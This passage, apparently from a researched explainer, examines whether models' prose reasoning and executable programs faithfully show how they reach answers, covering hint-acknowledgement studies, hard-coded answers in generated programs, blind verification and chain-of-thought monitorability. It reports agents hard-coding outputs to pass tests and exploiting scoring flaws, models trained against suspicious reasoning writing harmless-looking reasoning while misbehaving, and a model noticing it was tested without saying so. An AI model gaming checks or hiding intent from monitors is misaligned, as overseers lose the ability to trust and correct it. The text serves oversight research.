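| Tags around the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

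The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. For DeepSeek-R1, which both tested, Young found 74.8% and the earlier study found 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

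The results depend heavily on the definition used. Young's second method, which searched the reasoning for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models under the first method, with 68.3%, and first under the second, with 98.9%. Acknowledgement also depends on the content of the hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since all of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, the rates may be a poor guide to cases where a hint leads a model to the right answer.

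Prose reasoning often mentions what influenced the answer and often doesn't, and no single percentage describes how often. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it classified 21.7% as relying on the prose being a true account of the model's computation. A paper could qualify by diagnosing a model's errors from its written reasoning. If a hint caused the error, a reader may still find a wrong step in the text, but correcting that step won't necessarily change the answer.

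Reasoning models write their final answer separately from their thinking, and Young's study used a keyword search to look for mentions of the hint in both. About 87.5% of the thinking passages mentioned it, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, so many answers may have been too short to mention anything else. Either way, the answers left out information that was in the thinking. An executable plan is usually part of the final answer, so it probably leaves out similar information, although Young did not test programs.

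### Programs that only return an answer

The code differs most from the model's reasoning when the model works out the answer first and then writes a program that only returns it. For the notebook problem, the whole program could be `profit = 65`. An interpreter would still run the code to produce the answer, but the execution trace would contain a single value and no steps to search for an error.

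In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found that such programs are common. They used Program of Thoughts prompting with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 sets of questions. On sets where a real program could solve most of the questions, more than half of the programs had the answer written into the code.

In one case, the question was how many large things in a picture are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. The program sets two counts to 0. The model then reasons in comments that two large objects, a blue metal sphere and a yellow metal object, are in front of the cyan object, and that one, the same blue sphere, is behind the brown ball. The next lines set the counts to 2 and 1, and the program returns 3. The correct answer is 1.

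A reader can find this fault from the comments. Only the blue sphere is on both lists, so the answer should be 1, and adding the two counts was a mistake. A reader couldn't tell this from the values 2 and 1 in the execution trace, because they don't show which objects the model counted. If the model had stored the two lists as variables and had the interpreter find the objects they share, the program would have returned 1.

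Stein and colleagues' method, PIPS, tries to get the model to write programs of that kind. Before solving a question, the model rates itself on ten points, such as how easily it could turn the question into code. A program or the model then uses these ratings to choose between code and prose. For code, the model first lists the relevant objects and their properties as structured data, then writes a program that takes this data as input. A checker, made up of a language model and an interpreter, looks for answers written directly into the code, unfinished parts and other errors, and sends the program back for revision if it finds any.

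On questions suited to code, this reduced the number of programs with written-in answers by as much as 75.6%. The effect on accuracy was smaller. Across 1,138 questions from a set of hard reasoning tasks, replacing a written-in answer with a calculation raised accuracy by 5.2 points, whereas fixing syntax errors in 200 programs raised it by 20.0 points. Written-in answers are often right, so checking only the answers will not reveal how many programs don't calculate them.

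Simple tests can expose some of these programs. If a plan calculates all six lines and then ends with `profit = 65`, the slice for `profit` contains only that last line. If the input changes from 40 notebooks to 50, the correct profit becomes $75, but the program still returns $65. Neither test shows whether the model already had an answer when it wrote a correct formula. A checker that requires real calculations could even lead a model to build a calculation around an answer it has already reached.

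Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from the question to structured data is not guaranteed to be faithful. If the model lists the wrong objects, or only those that fit an answer it was already likely to give, the program will still run correctly on that list. Lyu and colleagues described the same limit at a slightly different point in the process.

### Code written after prose reasoning

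Reasoning models often write a good deal of prose before they write a program. In Young's study, the median length of thinking on multiple-choice questions ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. If a model solves the whole problem in its thinking and then writes code, the code is a summary of the solution. The summary may be accurate, and the interpreter still prevents arithmetic slips, but the code leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for choosing one approach over another.

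An older experiment gives some idea of how much of the answer the prose plan determines before the model writes any code. In *FLARE*, Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) had models write a plan in prose, then a program in the logic language Prolog, and then a simulated run of the program. They compared this with asking for the answer straight after the plan. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 answered 36.1% of questions correctly from the plan alone and 68.1% with the code and simulated run. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, it scored 62.3% and 65.5%. Another model, CmDR+, fell from 75.7% to 70.8% on StrategyQA when the code and simulated run were added.

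The code and simulated run therefore contributed much to the answers in arithmetic but little on general-knowledge questions, where guessing alone would get about half right. These models did not think at length before answering, but a current model may well solve a grade-school problem in its thinking before it writes the program. The arithmetic program would then also be a summary of reasoning already done.

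Arakelyan and colleagues also ran the programs in a Prolog interpreter and compared each run with the model's simulation of it. They call this similarity faithfulness, and models whose simulations were closer to the interpreter's runs tended to be more accurate. Faithfulness in this sense measures how closely a model follows its own program after writing it, but not whether the program reflects how the model first approached the question.

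A model may have already decided on its answer before it writes the prose that precedes the code. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A program that perfectly matches prose written after that point would still not record how the model reached its answer.

### Re-running an explanation without the question

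Another approach is to turn the model's reasoning into steps that another system can carry out, and check whether they lead to the same answer. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) calls these steps an executable explanation. It names the operation at each step but must not state any intermediate result or the final answer. A second system, called a blind verifier, carries out the steps without seeing the question, so the steps have to include whatever facts and figures it needs. The verifier combines a language model, which interprets the steps, with ordinary software for tasks such as arithmetic.

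Yang's main measure is the share of the model's correct answers that the verifier also reaches. If N_orig is the number of questions the model got right and N_joint the number that both got right, then

`consistency = N_joint / N_orig`

The table shows averages over four ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, with 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Model correct (%) | Consistency (%) |
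|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 93.2 | 98.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| CRUXEval | Predicting what code does | 44.9 | 94.9 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 70.0 | 85.8 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 24.0 | 38.5 |

High consistency means that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer. Yang attributes the low consistency on HotpotQA to the need to look up facts that the steps don't contain. The way the prompt asks for reasoning can evidently also determine whether the written steps are complete. On BBH, two of the four prompts gave almost the same accuracy, 71.5% and 70.0%, but their consistency was 95.8% and 45.7%.

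A plan's steps can be sufficient to produce the answer without being the steps the model used. A model that remembered the answer to the notebook problem could write the six correct steps, and the verifier would get $65 from them. In the triangle example, the model's answer is right but its written steps lead to 33. The verifier would detect that mismatch, so the test is useful for finding explanations that can't account for the model's answer.

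Yang's definition is also of limited help in finding errors, because it counts an explanation as trustworthy only if the verifier reaches the correct answer. The steps of Fault B would therefore not count as trustworthy, although they explain exactly where $105 came from. To locate an error, a person needs a faithful account of a wrong answer, and the consistency measure excludes wrong answers.

### What prose can show that a program leaves out

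A finished program records only the choices the model kept. In Fault C, the model might have written in prose that "$1 off" could mean a discount of $1 or a price of $1, and that it would assume a price. That sentence would have shown a reader the misreading. The program contains only `price_rest = 1`, which looks no more doubtful than any other line. An interpreter can't detect translation errors like this one, so the model's prose may help a reader find them more than the execution trace does.

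Prose can also show motives. Suppose an agent has to write a function that passes a set of tests, and its code returns a fixed number for the input used in one of them. The code shows the special case, but not whether the agent meant it as a temporary stand-in or as a way to pass the test without computing the answer. The agent's reasoning may show which. Barez and colleagues, who are sceptical of prose as an explanation, cite work by Baker and colleagues in which such reasoning revealed agents exploiting flaws in how their work was scored.

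This is the main reason that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, want developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Their argument is about monitoring, or reading a model's reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. For this purpose, the prose must contain some evidence of the intention, but it doesn't have to be a complete account of the computation.

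Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to expect such evidence. On difficult tasks, current models have to write out intermediate steps because of how they are built, and they are bad at leaving information out even when told to. The first reason helps explain why the hint experiments look discouraging. A model can switch to option B without writing anything about the hint because choosing an option doesn't take a long calculation. But it may be unable to carry out a plan to deceive someone over many steps without writing parts of the plan down.

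Korbak also lists four threats to readable reasoning. Models may drift away from ordinary English, training may put direct or indirect pressure on the reasoning, and new designs may let models reason in numbers instead of words. Barez and colleagues cite an example of direct pressure from Baker and colleagues, in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning during training learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. In the post announcing *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the researchers describe monitoring as a medium-term measure that may not work for far more capable systems, even if these still reason in English.

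*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit information the monitor needs, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misinterpret it. A short program with clear variable names is easy to understand, but it is likely to omit doubts and motives. The study also found that training can make prose reasoning more useful to a monitor, though it is still unknown whether this lasts through further training.

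A system can keep the model's thinking along with the program and its execution trace, and compare them. If the thinking gives a price of $4 but the code contains `price_rest = 1`, the disagreement shows where to look for the error. The comparison won't reveal a misreading that appears in both.

### The computation inside the network

Even a complete and sincere explanation in prose might not describe what happens inside the network. Barez and colleagues discuss research by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation used approximate values, adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts also handled the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

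An executable plan avoids this problem because the model only writes `36 + 59` and the interpreter does the addition, so it no longer matters how the network would have added the numbers. But the network still had to choose to add those two numbers, and the code doesn't describe that choice any better than prose does. In Fault B, the model may have repeated `sold_full` because it had just used the name in line 4, or because it had lost track of how many notebooks remained, and the code is consistent with both explanations.

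A model's activations can sometimes reveal what its text omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers used a model's activations, read before it had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would use a planted hint. The classifiers did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations into sentences and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but did not write this down.

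Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that such methods are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
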